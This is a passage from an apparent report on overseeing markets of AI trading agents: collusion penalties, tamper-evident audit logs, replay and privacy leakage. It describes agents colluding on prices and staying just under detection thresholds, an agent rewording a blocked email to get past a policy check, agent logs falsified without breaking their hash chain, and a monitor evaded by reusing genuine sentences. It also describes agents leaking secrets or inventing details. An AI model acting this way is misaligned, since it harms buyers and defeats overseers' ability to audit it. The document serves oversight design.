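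The detector and the final score both rely on market concentration and specialisation, so it is hard to know whether the firms stopped colluding or only stopped colluding in the way the researchers measured. Suppose each firm makes 20 units of each product instead of the 30 it would make under competition. Prices would be high, but neither firm would dominate a product or specialise, so the run would score close to zero. The researchers had also chosen the fine rates and other settings partly by how well they reduced severe scores in earlier trials. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs, which rules out one kind of bias, but the system is still tuned to the measure used to judge it. Total profit fell by 16%, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines, so it may not mean that buyers paid less.

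It is also unclear how much the fines added, because each firm received a notice every round as well. The notice gave the firm's status, its rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities", which lowers the score. The written ban had also told firms not to specialise, so the advice alone probably doesn't explain the result. But a personal notice that updates every round is much more prominent than a fixed paragraph. Separating the two effects would have required one condition with notices but no fines, and another with fines but no notices.

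Garra ran something close to the second of these. Its software tracked how far the average price over the last 25 rounds exceeded the competitive price, and used this to set a notional chance of detection. It multiplied that chance by a running total of each firm's recent overcharges and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. Nobody told the agents about the rule, so they saw only lower profits.

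With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the penalty reduced the collusion index from 0.57 to 0.08. A written warning that a regulator was watching, without a penalty, reduced it only to 0.24. Six of the seven runs with the warning still ended above the competitive price, compared with three of the seven with the penalty. A search of the agents' notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had recognised the rule. They seem to have lowered their prices only because high prices were no longer profitable.

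This is good evidence that a penalty can work without a notice, but it is preliminary because it comes from a single model and seven runs per condition. The software also had access to the exact competitive price, which no real market operator knows.

Penalties have not always had a clear effect. In *Position*, a language model acted as a warden and set the fines, with instructions to lower prices while fining as little as possible. Two small DeepSeek agents captured 44% of the possible extra profit without the warden and 39% with it. With three firms, the share rose from 15% to 31% when the warden was added. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the warden made any difference.

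The warden took about 3% to 4% of profits in these two cases, and Garra's rule took about 5% by the end of the runs, so the size of the fines probably doesn't explain why only one of them worked. More likely, Garra's rule worked because its fine rose with every extra cent of overcharge, so an agent could learn from its profits that a lower price was better. The warden's fines may have seemed random to the agents. The agents also ran on different models, which could explain some of the difference in results.

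In the same paper, GPT-5.4 obeyed a plain written instruction to avoid collusion. Its share of the extra profit fell from 20% to zero, and its price almost exactly matched the competitive price. Given the same instruction, the small DeepSeek model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less, which left both the firms and their customers worse off. A researcher who looked only at the fall in profit would have concluded that the instruction worked.

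The GPT-5.4 result is some evidence that written bans can restrain agents even when collusion is profitable. Adding a ban takes almost no effort, so an operator should include one. But the operator doesn't choose which models suppliers use or what else their prompts contain. A supplier that profits from high prices also has little reason to pass the ban on to its agent, so the operator still needs penalties for such suppliers.

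Adding a competitor may work better than either. Garra also added a third seller that set random prices close to the old competitive price. The two language-model agents then priced below the new competitive level in all 14 runs, across both prompts. Part of that drop comes from buyers having more choice, and prices that low might not be sustainable. Still, a market operator that suspects two lettuce growers of collusion could try to recruit a third before issuing fines.

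### False accusations and gamed thresholds

Every detector sometimes accuses the innocent. Two growers may raise their prices on the same day because diesel went up, or each may specialise because its soil suits one crop. Such mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. Let q be the chance that an honest supplier receives the same penalty by mistake. Honesty then pays π_N − qS instead of π_N, and the condition becomes

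(p − q)S ≥ Δπ.

If a colluding supplier has a 25% chance of being penalized each round and an honest supplier has a 5% chance, the smallest penalty that deters a $200 gain from collusion is $1,000, compared with $800 if honest suppliers were never penalized. At $1,000, an honest supplier would lose $50 a round on average. If honest and colluding suppliers were equally likely to be penalized, no penalty could deter collusion.

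False accusations can easily outnumber true ones when collusion is rare. Suppose the detector examines 1,000 cases and suppliers collude in 20 of them. At the same detection and error rates, it would catch 5 of the 20 and wrongly accuse 49 of the 980 honest suppliers, so about nine in ten accusations would be false. A ladder of penalties reduces the damage because a mistaken warning carries no fine, and only repeated evidence leads to one. In the Cournot experiment, the controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted for enough rounds.

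Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their detector to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some early collusion. Their results don't show how well this worked. Nearly half of the runs under enforcement ended with only mild signs of collusion. The sanctions may have stopped collusion in those runs, or some may have penalized firms that were already competing. To measure false alarms, an operator could run the detector on past data from periods when it has good reason to think the market was competitive.

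Agents can also learn to stay just inside a threshold. One requirement for restoration in the Cournot experiment was a concentration index of 0.65 or lower. A firm can have 77% of a product's sales and still meet this requirement, because 0.77² + 0.23² is just under 0.65. In Garra's experiment, the software treated average prices up to a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price as barely suspicious. An agent that knew this could have charged $1.56 instead of $1.47 indefinitely and paid almost nothing in penalties.

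Warnings that carry no fine create another loophole. A supplier could collude until it receives a warning, behave until the warning expires and then start again, without ever being fined. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such cycles among the weaknesses future tests should look for. One remedy is to keep old warnings on file, so that a third warning within three months automatically brings a fine. Their system can also vary the timing of sanctions at random, which makes them harder to plan around.

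Keeping the thresholds secret would prevent some of this, and it caused no difficulty in Garra's simulation. But in a real market, the operator would be fining suppliers under a rule they could not have read. The operator could instead publish the rule and the fines but choose at random which weeks to examine closely.

### Reputation and deposits

Traders can penalize an agent with a bad reputation by taking their business elsewhere. This works for breaches that a trading partner notices, such as late deliveries or cancelled reservations. It is much less useful against price fixing, because a retailer can see that lettuce is expensive but not why, and has nobody to switch to if all the suppliers collude.

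The experimental evidence is also weaker for reputation than for prevention. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews several tests of institutions for language-model agents. One of them, CoopEval, compared four ways of sustaining cooperation when each agent gains by cheating. Contracts and mediation worked far better than reputation or letting the agents meet repeatedly. In another test, a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The paper's own experiments also favoured prevention over punishment.

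The wholesale market could copy the mediator by holding a retailer's payment until the produce arrives. A supplier that fails to deliver would then get nothing, and nobody would have to investigate it, rate it or collect a fine. Holding payment wouldn't help with price fixing, because both sides of an overpriced sale do what they agreed to do.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets for AI agents that combine economic incentives and reputation with safeguards inside each agent, monitoring and regulation. It argues that such layers protect a market well if each tends to fail for different reasons. It is useful to check whether this is true of any set of penalties. For example, if the operator calculates both fines and reputation scores from the same platform records, an agent that makes its deals by email avoids both.

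A deposit is money that a principal hands over in advance and loses if its agent breaks a rule. It avoids the need to collect a fine from a company that can't pay, or that has left and returned under a new name. The same deterrence condition determines its size. The deposit for late cancellations can be small because the platform records every one, so p is 1. If an extra lettuce reservation is worth $30 to a retailer in added flexibility, a $30 deposit removes the reason to overbook, and an honest retailer gets its money back when it collects the lettuce.

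Price fixing is harder to deter with deposits. If sixty suppliers each deposited $4,000, they would have $240,000 tied up in the operator's account. A large grower could easily afford this, but a small one might have to borrow the money or leave the market, and its departure would make collusion among the remaining suppliers easier. A deposit guarantees payment but doesn't reduce false accusations, because someone still has to decide when a supplier forfeits it. The operator shouldn't keep the forfeited money, or it would profit from finding breaches.

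### Whether agents can police each other

An operator might hope to save money by letting agents penalise each other. Economists have studied this in people using the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything. In the version with penalties, players can pay one token to take three from another player. This usually raises people's contributions, though the player who imposes the penalty pays for it and everyone shares the benefit.

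In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents chose in each round whether to join a group with penalties and rewards or one without. Seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In the human experiment that inspired the design, about 93% of players had joined the group with penalties by the end. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B agents joined it in over 98% of cases, and the Llama agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average. But agents using o1-mini, an early reasoning model, joined it only 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens.

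The models that cooperated well did so with almost no punishment. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every 20 rewards and GPT-4o practically never. Punishment can also lose a group more than it gains, since each use destroys four tokens in total. Groups of o3-mini agents at the highest reasoning setting punished nearly as often as they rewarded. They earned 37 tokens a round on average, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The results show how widely models can differ, but all of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

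Later tests have cast more doubt on peer penalties. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that adding these penalties lowered final contributions at all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens out of 20. Among people, the same change raised contributions by about 12 tokens. Some of the models punished the players who had contributed most, starting in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for. These are small, old models, and the software that read their answers counted any unclear reply as no punishment. However, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that peer penalties also lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare.

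When agents write their own rules, they don't seem to favour letting one agent pay to punish another. In the 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026) in which agents deliberated about their rules, they never proposed this. They proposed only penalties that an administrator would apply.

In a market, there is a stronger reason to leave penalties to the operator. Cartels are thought to hold together by retaliating against sellers that cut their prices. If selling agents could fine one another, two colluding suppliers could fine a third that undercut them. Agents should be able to report a breach, but an independent party should decide how to respond.

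### Penalties that miss the principal

In these simulations only the agent's profit is at stake, so a fine always falls on the decision-maker. In a real market the agent sets the price but the supplier owns the money, so the agent has no savings to lose. Suspending the agent achieves little if the supplier can start a copy. Deducting points from an agent's platform score may change what it does next, but gives the supplier no reason to choose a less collusive agent or rewrite the current one's prompt.

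Human competition authorities face a similar gap between a company and its managers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an Australian case in which two waste companies, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to raise their prices. The Federal Court removed the profit by fining Bingo AU$30 million and Aussie Skips AU$3.5 million. It also punished the two former chief executives, who had made the decision, with community-based orders, personal fines and five-year bans from managing corporations.

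The opposite failure is also possible with AI agents. If the operator only invoices the supplier's accounts department at the end of the month, the fine never reaches the agent, which keeps charging the same price. The operator should charge the supplier and also include the fine in the profit figures that the agent receives, as Garra's software did. A supplier that rents its agent from a software company may be unable to change how the agent sets prices, so its contract should let it switch the agent off.

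## Recording what agents say and do

An operator needs evidence of what a supplier's agent did to justify fining the supplier, and the supplier needs evidence to dispute the fine. Suppose a supplier invoices the grocery chain $1.55 for each lettuce, but the chain says the agents agreed on $1.35. To settle the dispute, an auditor has to reconstruct who sent each message and under whose authority, what the recipient knew when it replied, which rule the policy engine applied, and what happened next.

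In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add that the auditor must be able to trust the evidence, and they show why a record of single actions is not enough. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewords it, tries again and sends it after a person approves it. The second attempt looks proper on its own, but an auditor who sees only that attempt can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule. A market's log should therefore include refused bids, retries and approvals as well as completed deals.

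Even a long log can lack the one field needed to check a rule. Suppose a rule forbids a selling agent from quoting a price to a retailer after opening that retailer's credit file. If the log lists the files each agent opened but not when, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and count it as neither compliance nor a breach. It therefore makes sense to choose the log's fields by working out what evidence each rule needs.

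### What a record contains

Below is a record of one message in the lettuce deal, the buying agent's offer of $1.35. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 2, Tuesday 05:42:10 |
| Correlation identifier | order-7731 |
| In reply to | Entry 1, the supplier's offer of $1.60 |
| Sender and recipient | The chain's buying agent (copy 3), the supplier's selling agent (copy 1) |
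| Authority | The chain's agent credential, with a limit of $20,000 a week |
| Software | Model version, settings and fingerprint of the tool list |
| Message type | Binding offer |
| Terms | 400 lettuces at $1.35, delivery by 06:00 on Thursday |
| What the recipient knew | Fingerprint of everything the selling agent's model had in front of it when it replied |
| Rule applied | Credit limit, version 7: allowed ($540 of the $6,200 still available) |
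| What happened next | See entry 3 (acceptance) and later entries for delivery and payment |
| Integrity | Both agents' signatures and the fingerprint of entry 1 |

Records of what agents do can easily omit the terms of a deal. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as who will receive an email. A record with only those fields might show that a buying agent "sent an offer", which would not settle a dispute about the price.

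The buying agent signs its offer, so the supplier can't later change $1.35 to $1.55 without invalidating the signature. In Zhou's design, the recipient also signs, so the supplier can't deny receiving the offer.

The correlation identifier is a label that the first agent creates and every later agent copies into its messages, tool calls and payments. If the buying agent asks a sub-agent to find a lorry, the request carries "order-7731", and the auditor can find every record of the task with one search. Each step's record usually includes its own identifier and that of the step that started it, so the auditor can see which agent delegated what. If one agent, such as the haulier's, doesn't pass the label on, the auditor has to match entries by time and content, which is unreliable when two retailers order 400 lettuces in the same minute.

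### A chain of three entries

A signature protects one message. A hash chain protects a sequence of them, because each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, but a much simpler formula shows how the chain works. Let each fingerprint be the last three digits of

31 × (previous fingerprint) + (number in the entry),

with 0 as the previous fingerprint for entry 1.

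| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing entry 2 to 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier offers lettuce at $1.60 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 2. Buying agent offers $1.35 | 135 | 095 | 115 |
| 3. Supplier accepts, for 400 lettuces | 400 | 345 | 965 |

Suppose an employee of the operator wants to help the supplier and changes the price in entry 2 from 135 to 155. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint gets 115, but the log still contains 095. If the employee replaces 095 with 115, entry 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 965 and the log contains 345. (With this formula, a forger could easily find another number that gives 095. SHA-256 is designed to make that infeasible.)

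The employee can hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint. Zhou's software took 0.448 milliseconds to add a signed record, so at that speed someone could rebuild a log of 100,000 entries in about 45 seconds. The rebuilt log would pass every internal check. If the agents have signed their messages, the operator can't invent a new price for them, but it might still leave a message out. Zhou's design relies on the operator not to omit or reorder records.

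The solution is to give the latest fingerprint to someone the operator doesn't control. If every retailer and supplier receives "345" at the end of the day, a rewritten log that ends in 965 won't match the fingerprint they hold. One fingerprint protects all the earlier entries, and with a real hash function it doesn't reveal the prices. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including trusted timestamping services, public logs and blockchains. It also warns that an append-only log on the operator's own systems still requires everyone to trust the operator.

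Published fingerprints have two weaknesses. The operator can still rewrite anything it has added since the last fingerprint, which could be up to a day's deals in a market that publishes daily. It could also give one fingerprint to the suppliers and another to the retailers, so the recipients need to compare theirs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a public log that independent witnesses co-sign.

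A log can keep a permanent chain without keeping every message forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while the chain remains checkable. Zhou's log holds only fingerprints of the contents. The two companies keep the text and produce it in a dispute, and the auditor checks it against the fingerprint. If both companies have deleted the text, nobody can recover it from the fingerprint. A rival could, however, work out a short entry from its fingerprint by guessing. There are only 101 possible prices from $1.00 to $2.00, so the rival could calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

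### Free text and structured hand-offs

An auditor also has to understand what the agents passed to each other. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a faulty message in ordinary language can still be usable even though it changes the information the next agent receives. For example, if "up to 400 lettuces" becomes "400 lettuces", the message still looks normal, but it no longer shows that 400 was a maximum.

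A structured hand-off puts the important content into fixed fields. The message format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has fields for the sender, recipient, conversation, time, message being answered, and message type, such as "propose", "accept" or "reject". Software can then find every acceptance that has no matching offer, which would be much harder with unstructured chat messages.

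Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested structured hand-offs on multiple-choice questions. A planning agent answered first, a second agent saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic could revise the result. The system saved each agent's answer in the same format, so Barrak could identify where errors began. For instance, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong for 40% of the questions from one set of exams. Tracing errors this way required the correct answers, which an operator investigating a bad deal usually doesn't have.

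Barrak also reports that structured hand-offs raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, from 61% to 98% on programming questions when Claude played all three roles. A difference in the prompts, or in how the software read the answers, is more likely to explain this gain than the hand-offs are. Claude got 46% of these questions wrong working alone but only 4% wrong as the planner, which answers before any hand-off. For some other combinations of models, accuracy barely changed or fell slightly.

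*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its experiment, one agent reads a request with two mandatory requirements and briefs two workers, and another agent merges the workers' proposals into a decision. The experiment compared free text, fixed fields and a checkable list. Each item in the list pairs a quotation from the request with a condition that code can test, such as "the two budgets total no more than 500". If the decision fails a test, the system allows one correction and refuses to act if the corrected decision also fails. The results below are for 48 invented tasks and a small model, Qwen3-8B.

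| Hand-off | Broke a requirement, no attack | Met all requirements, no attack | Broke a requirement after tampering in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixed fields | 56.2% | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Checkable list, unsigned | 14.6% | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| Checkable list, signed | 14.6% | 43.8% | 0% |

Fixed fields alone made little difference. The improvement came from conditions that code could test. These mostly stopped bad decisions and hardly raised the share of correct ones. In 61 cases where the first decision broke a requirement, the code caught 79% and a language model with the same information caught 59%. The code also raised far fewer false alarms.

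The signature eliminated breaches after tampering because the system refused to act on almost every altered list. But it gave no protection against errors made before signing. When an attacker added one malicious line before the first agent wrote the list, the share of runs that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5%. With two other small models, it rose to 64% and 97%. In all these failures, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. An extra check stopped all these attacks but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

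In the wholesale market, the log should therefore include the retailer's original instruction as well as the buying agent's structured order. A valid signature on an order for 4,000 lettuces proves that the agent placed it, but the auditor needs the original instruction to discover that the retailer wanted 400.

### Replaying a negotiation

Replay means rerunning part of the process from the record. This is straightforward for a deterministic policy engine like the one Kaptein and colleagues describe, which should reach the same decision given the recorded execution path and shared state.

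Rerunning an agent's language model is harder because its output may differ each time, even on the most predictable setting. The auditor needs everything the model received, in order, plus the exact model version, its settings and any random seed. The provider must still offer that version. The auditor also needs the stored results of each tool call, because a live call would return today's stock levels and might place another order. Datasets built for studying failures can also include the runnable system, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies with each recorded run.

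Since one rerun proves little, the auditor should do many. Suppose a buying agent with a $1.40 limit paid $1.60, and it exceeds the limit in 8 of 100 reruns. The original purchase is consistent with the agent's normal behavior, and the retailer should expect it to happen again. If the agent never exceeds the limit in the reruns, the record may be wrong or incomplete, but the purchase may also have been a rare event. Something that happens 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns.

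The recorded input also has to be genuine. A dishonest agent could invent an input that makes its behaviour look reasonable, so Zhou uses the version that the previous agent signed. In a series of agents, a gap in the replay limits what can be checked after it. If the haulier's agent can't be rerun, replaying the warehouse agent can show that it handled the haulier's message properly, but not whether that message was true.

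### What logging costs and what current systems record

Logging adds little delay. In Zhou's test with five agents, identity checks, tool checks and signed records together took about 10 milliseconds of a task that lasted about a minute. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action against policy and writes a signed, chained record. Zhou's entries are about 250 bytes each, so a market with 100,000 messages a day would add 25 megabytes a day. But those entries contain fingerprints rather than full text, which takes much more space to store.

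Few systems keep a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and found none that kept such a record. Three kept an append-only log, but the program that ran the agent wrote it. The paper also cites Dapr, a toolkit for distributed software, which introduced tamper detection for its workflow histories in June 2026 but leaves it off by default.

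OpenTelemetry, the standard tracing system in industry, links each step to the one that started it and usually stores inputs and outputs in full. According to Zhou, these traces record a function's name but not an agent's verified identity, and anyone with access to the storage can alter them undetected. A2A lets agents sign the descriptions they publish but has no fields for protecting their messages, as Chen and colleagues note. One proposal to fill such gaps, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is an internet draft that describes how to send audit information alongside ordinary web requests.

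From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require certain high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, and a vegetable-buying agent may not count as high-risk.

### What an intact log does not prove

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. Zhao proves this by comparing two situations that produce identical logs. In a market, for example, a selling agent might send only the messages in its log, or it might also send a rival a message that it never records. The signatures and fingerprints are valid in both cases, so no test of the log alone can tell them apart.

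The program that runs a coding agent also writes its log. Dai and colleagues made one such program falsify its log as it worked. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, yet the log's hash chain was still valid in all 28. Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, an unmodified coding agent, rejected some of its model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections in 19 of 28 runs.

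Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, the model that best distinguished altered records from genuine ones detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Human readers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A second record, written by someone else, works much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the agent's program and its model, every process the program started and every file it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own log to find events the agent may have left out or made up. On runs with a model they had not used before, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An attacker that knew the rules got past the comparison in all 35 attempts by reusing genuine sentences, until the researchers changed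 one line of code.

The operator of a wholesale market can already compare a selling agent's log with several independent records, including the platform's messages, the warehouse's delivery notes and the bank's payments. Figuera suggests that the service receiving an agent's request should also sign a receipt and send it, encrypted, to the agent's owner. This would help a retailer whose own agent is faulty or compromised. It wouldn't expose two suppliers' agents that exchange prices by email, because neither supplier would want its agent to issue a receipt.

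A claim of good conduct is therefore much easier to disprove than to prove. For example, one authenticated message to a competitor about prices disproves the claim "our agent never discusses prices with competitors", but proving it requires records that would have captured every such message.

Even a complete log would not establish why an agent acted. It may show that the agent wrote "I raised the price because diesel costs more", but not that diesel was the reason. In the pricing experiment in *Position*, a model that read agents' reasoning could not tell how collusive they were. Dai and colleagues found that models reviewing logs also rely too heavily on the agent's own account. The models overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence was supported by something other than the agent's words. Similarly, Zhao notes that a recorded approval doesn't show what the approver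 understood.

Finally, agents may have communicated somewhere that wasn't logged, or in messages whose real meaning a human reader would miss. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues closed off other routes by running each agent on a network whose only exit passed through their logging software. No outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. A grocery chain could do the same with its own agents, but a market operator can't impose it on agents that run on suppliers' computers.

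## Choosing who may see agents' communications

A market's log can be complete without being open to everyone. The operator has to decide who may read each message or price, in how much detail and how soon. The wholesale market might start with this arrangement:

| Who | What they see, and when | What it is for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Everything its own agent sends and receives, immediately | Catching mistakes | The other side's messages may contain secrets |
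| Counterparty | Messages addressed to it, immediately | Reaching a deal | It learns the principal's price limit |
| Market operator | All messages on the platform, immediately | Enforcing the rules | Theft or misuse of every trader's data |
| Auditor | Records of a disputed deal, after a complaint | Settling the dispute | Nobody examines deals without a complaint |
| Regulator | Sales figures regularly, full records on formal request | Investigating cartels | The request may come too late |
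| Public | Average prices, after a delay | Checking whether prices are fair | Suppliers use the figures to watch each other |

The auditor needs to see the messages that led to a deal as well as the final contract. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. Checking only the final output would have missed the leak.

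### What to tell the other side

A selling agent that learned the most a buyer would pay could charge that price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how much agents should know about each other, using ten models and several kinds of market. In their auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a matched pair traded if the bid was at least the asking price. Agents knew either how the others ranked in value or cost, or the exact figures. In their trading game, two agents negotiated a swap of goods, knowing either which goods the other side preferred or exactly how much it valued them.

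| Market and model | Share of possible gains with rankings only | With exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Trading game, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading game, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Exact figures hurt the auctions because sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Suppose a crate of lettuce costs a grower $12 and is worth $18 to a retailer. If both know this, the grower may ask $17 and the retailer may bid $13, so they don't trade, although any price in between would have benefited both. This mistake did more harm than it would in a negotiation because the auctions allowed no second bid.

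When agents could bargain over a single item, exact figures helped some of them agree but made the terms more lopsided. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but a seller that made the first offer took an average of 98.7% of the gain.

More detail helped when the deal was complicated. With ten goods to trade instead of two, exact figures improved the result for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A retailer ordering dozens of products could therefore let its agent reveal which products matter most while keeping its price limits secret. It should test this with the models it uses, since Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol responded to the same information in opposite ways.

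### How agents leak what they should keep

Agents often leak a secret because it explains what they are asking for. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations designed around this problem. In each, three to seven agents with conflicting interests have up to ten rounds to agree on one proposal. Each agent's private facts affect what it should accept, so it can't simply ignore them. In one negotiation over a power line, an official's agent knows that a confidential data centre will raise demand by 15%. While arguing for a faster schedule, it tells the utility's agent that a huge new project is coming.

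After each negotiation, GPT-5 read the transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact. GPT-5 agents leaked 35.1% of these facts when the prompt did not identify which ones were private, and 25.0% when it listed them and the penalties for disclosing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents leaked 56.0% without these instructions and 50.7% with them. Most of the leaks were hints. With the list, GPT-5 agents fully revealed only 5.0% of the facts.

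Leaking did not bring many agreements. Without the explicit list, all the agents accepted the same proposal in 5.3% of negotiations with GPT-5 and in none with Claude Opus 4.1. Juneja and colleagues also scored the latest proposal by how many of the task's conditions it met, and these scores tended to rise with leakage. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally scored the highest, so a more capable model can sometimes leak less and still score higher.

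*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found no such exception among seven small or older open models. The models that shared more of what a task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. Leakage rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six.

Current models still have this problem. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace tasks such as assigning jobs or planning a hospital discharge. Every task could be solved without violating privacy, and the agents were instructed to protect it. In systems with one agent per employee, between 79.6% and 100% of runs leaked something or failed to collect a fact the task needed. This measure is strict because one missing fact counts as a failure, and the rate for individual facts is lower. When agents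 running on Fable 5.1 passed messages directly to each other, 11.4% of the facts they should have withheld leaked in at least one of three runs, and they collected 67.5% of the facts they needed.

The type of fact made a large difference. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent with access to everything almost never shared personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it shared 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason why someone was unavailable at ten o'clock. Similarly, a buying agent probably won't mention its manager's divorce, but it may well explain that it needs lettuce by Thursday because the chain's cold store has broken down. The supplier would then know that it can charge more.

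Strict secrecy causes failures too. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that had different owners, a shared goal and facts they could not disclose. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, the pairs completed 71.3% of tasks, compared with 81.8% without privacy limits. They completed the task and kept every secret in only 54.3% of cases. Some agents became too vague to be useful. Others invented details to replace the ones they couldn't share, which accounted for 41% of the sampled task failures. An invented detail can cause more trouble than a leak, for example when a buying agent makes up a delivery time to avoid revealing the real one.

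About three-quarters of the worst privacy breaches in these tests came within an agent's first three messages, so a retailer should check opening messages especially carefully. Better instructions may not be enough, since *AgentSocialBench* (2026) reports that teaching agents how to describe sensitive facts in general terms made them discuss those facts more. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents also became more likely to disclose sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so.

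Filters help, but they also remove useful information. The least damaging filter that Gupta and colleagues tried on GPT-5.6 Sol cut inappropriate sharing from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts the model collected also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. The safest approach is not to give the agent secrets it doesn't need. The buying agent needs to know that the lettuce must arrive by Thursday, but not about the cold store.

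### How open prices can support collusion

Published prices help colluding suppliers catch anyone who offers a discount. Stigler (1964) treated policing a cartel as a problem of information, because a member can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price and the cartel has to find out who is cheating.

Suppose two suppliers have agreed to charge $1.60 for a lettuce that costs them $1.30. Each sells 1,000 a day and earns $300. One secretly offers a few retailers a price of $1.50 and wins 200 sales a day from its rival, which adds $40 to its daily profit. When the rival finds out, it starts a price war. Both charge $1.40 for five days and earn $100 a day instead of $300, so the cheating supplier loses $1,000 in profit.

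The discount pays only if

d × g > L,

where d is the number of days before the rival finds out, g is the extra daily profit and L is the loss from the price war. Here that means 40d > 1,000, or more than 25 days.

| How the rival finds out | Extra profit before the price war | Net result for the cheating supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prices published the next day | $40 | −$960 |
| Prices published after a week | $280 | −$720 |
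| Prices published after 30 days | $1,200 | +$200 |
| From its own sales, after about 36 days | $1,440 | +$440 |

The last row applies if the operator publishes nothing. The rival sees its sales fall but can't immediately tell why. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when you expected to lose 15 could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 suggests the die is unfair. If the rival's daily sales normally vary by about 400 (one standard deviation), a daily shortfall of 200 takes 36 days to stand out clearly (three standard errors).

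In this example, a one-week delay would not make the cartel less stable. A delay of more than 25 days would make the discount profitable, but a delay beyond 36 days would have no further effect, because the rival would already have noticed the discount from its own sales. If sales were steadier, the rival could detect the discount within days, and no delay in publication would help. Delay works best when discounts are private, demand is erratic and the operator waits long enough. The numbers are invented, and a real operator would have to estimate them.

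Averages can also hide discounts, but only if there are enough sellers. Suppose the operator publishes an average lettuce price of $1.55. With two suppliers of equal size, the one charging $1.60 can work out that its rival charged $1.50. With ten, one supplier's ten-cent discount moves the average by one cent, and the others can't tell who offered it.

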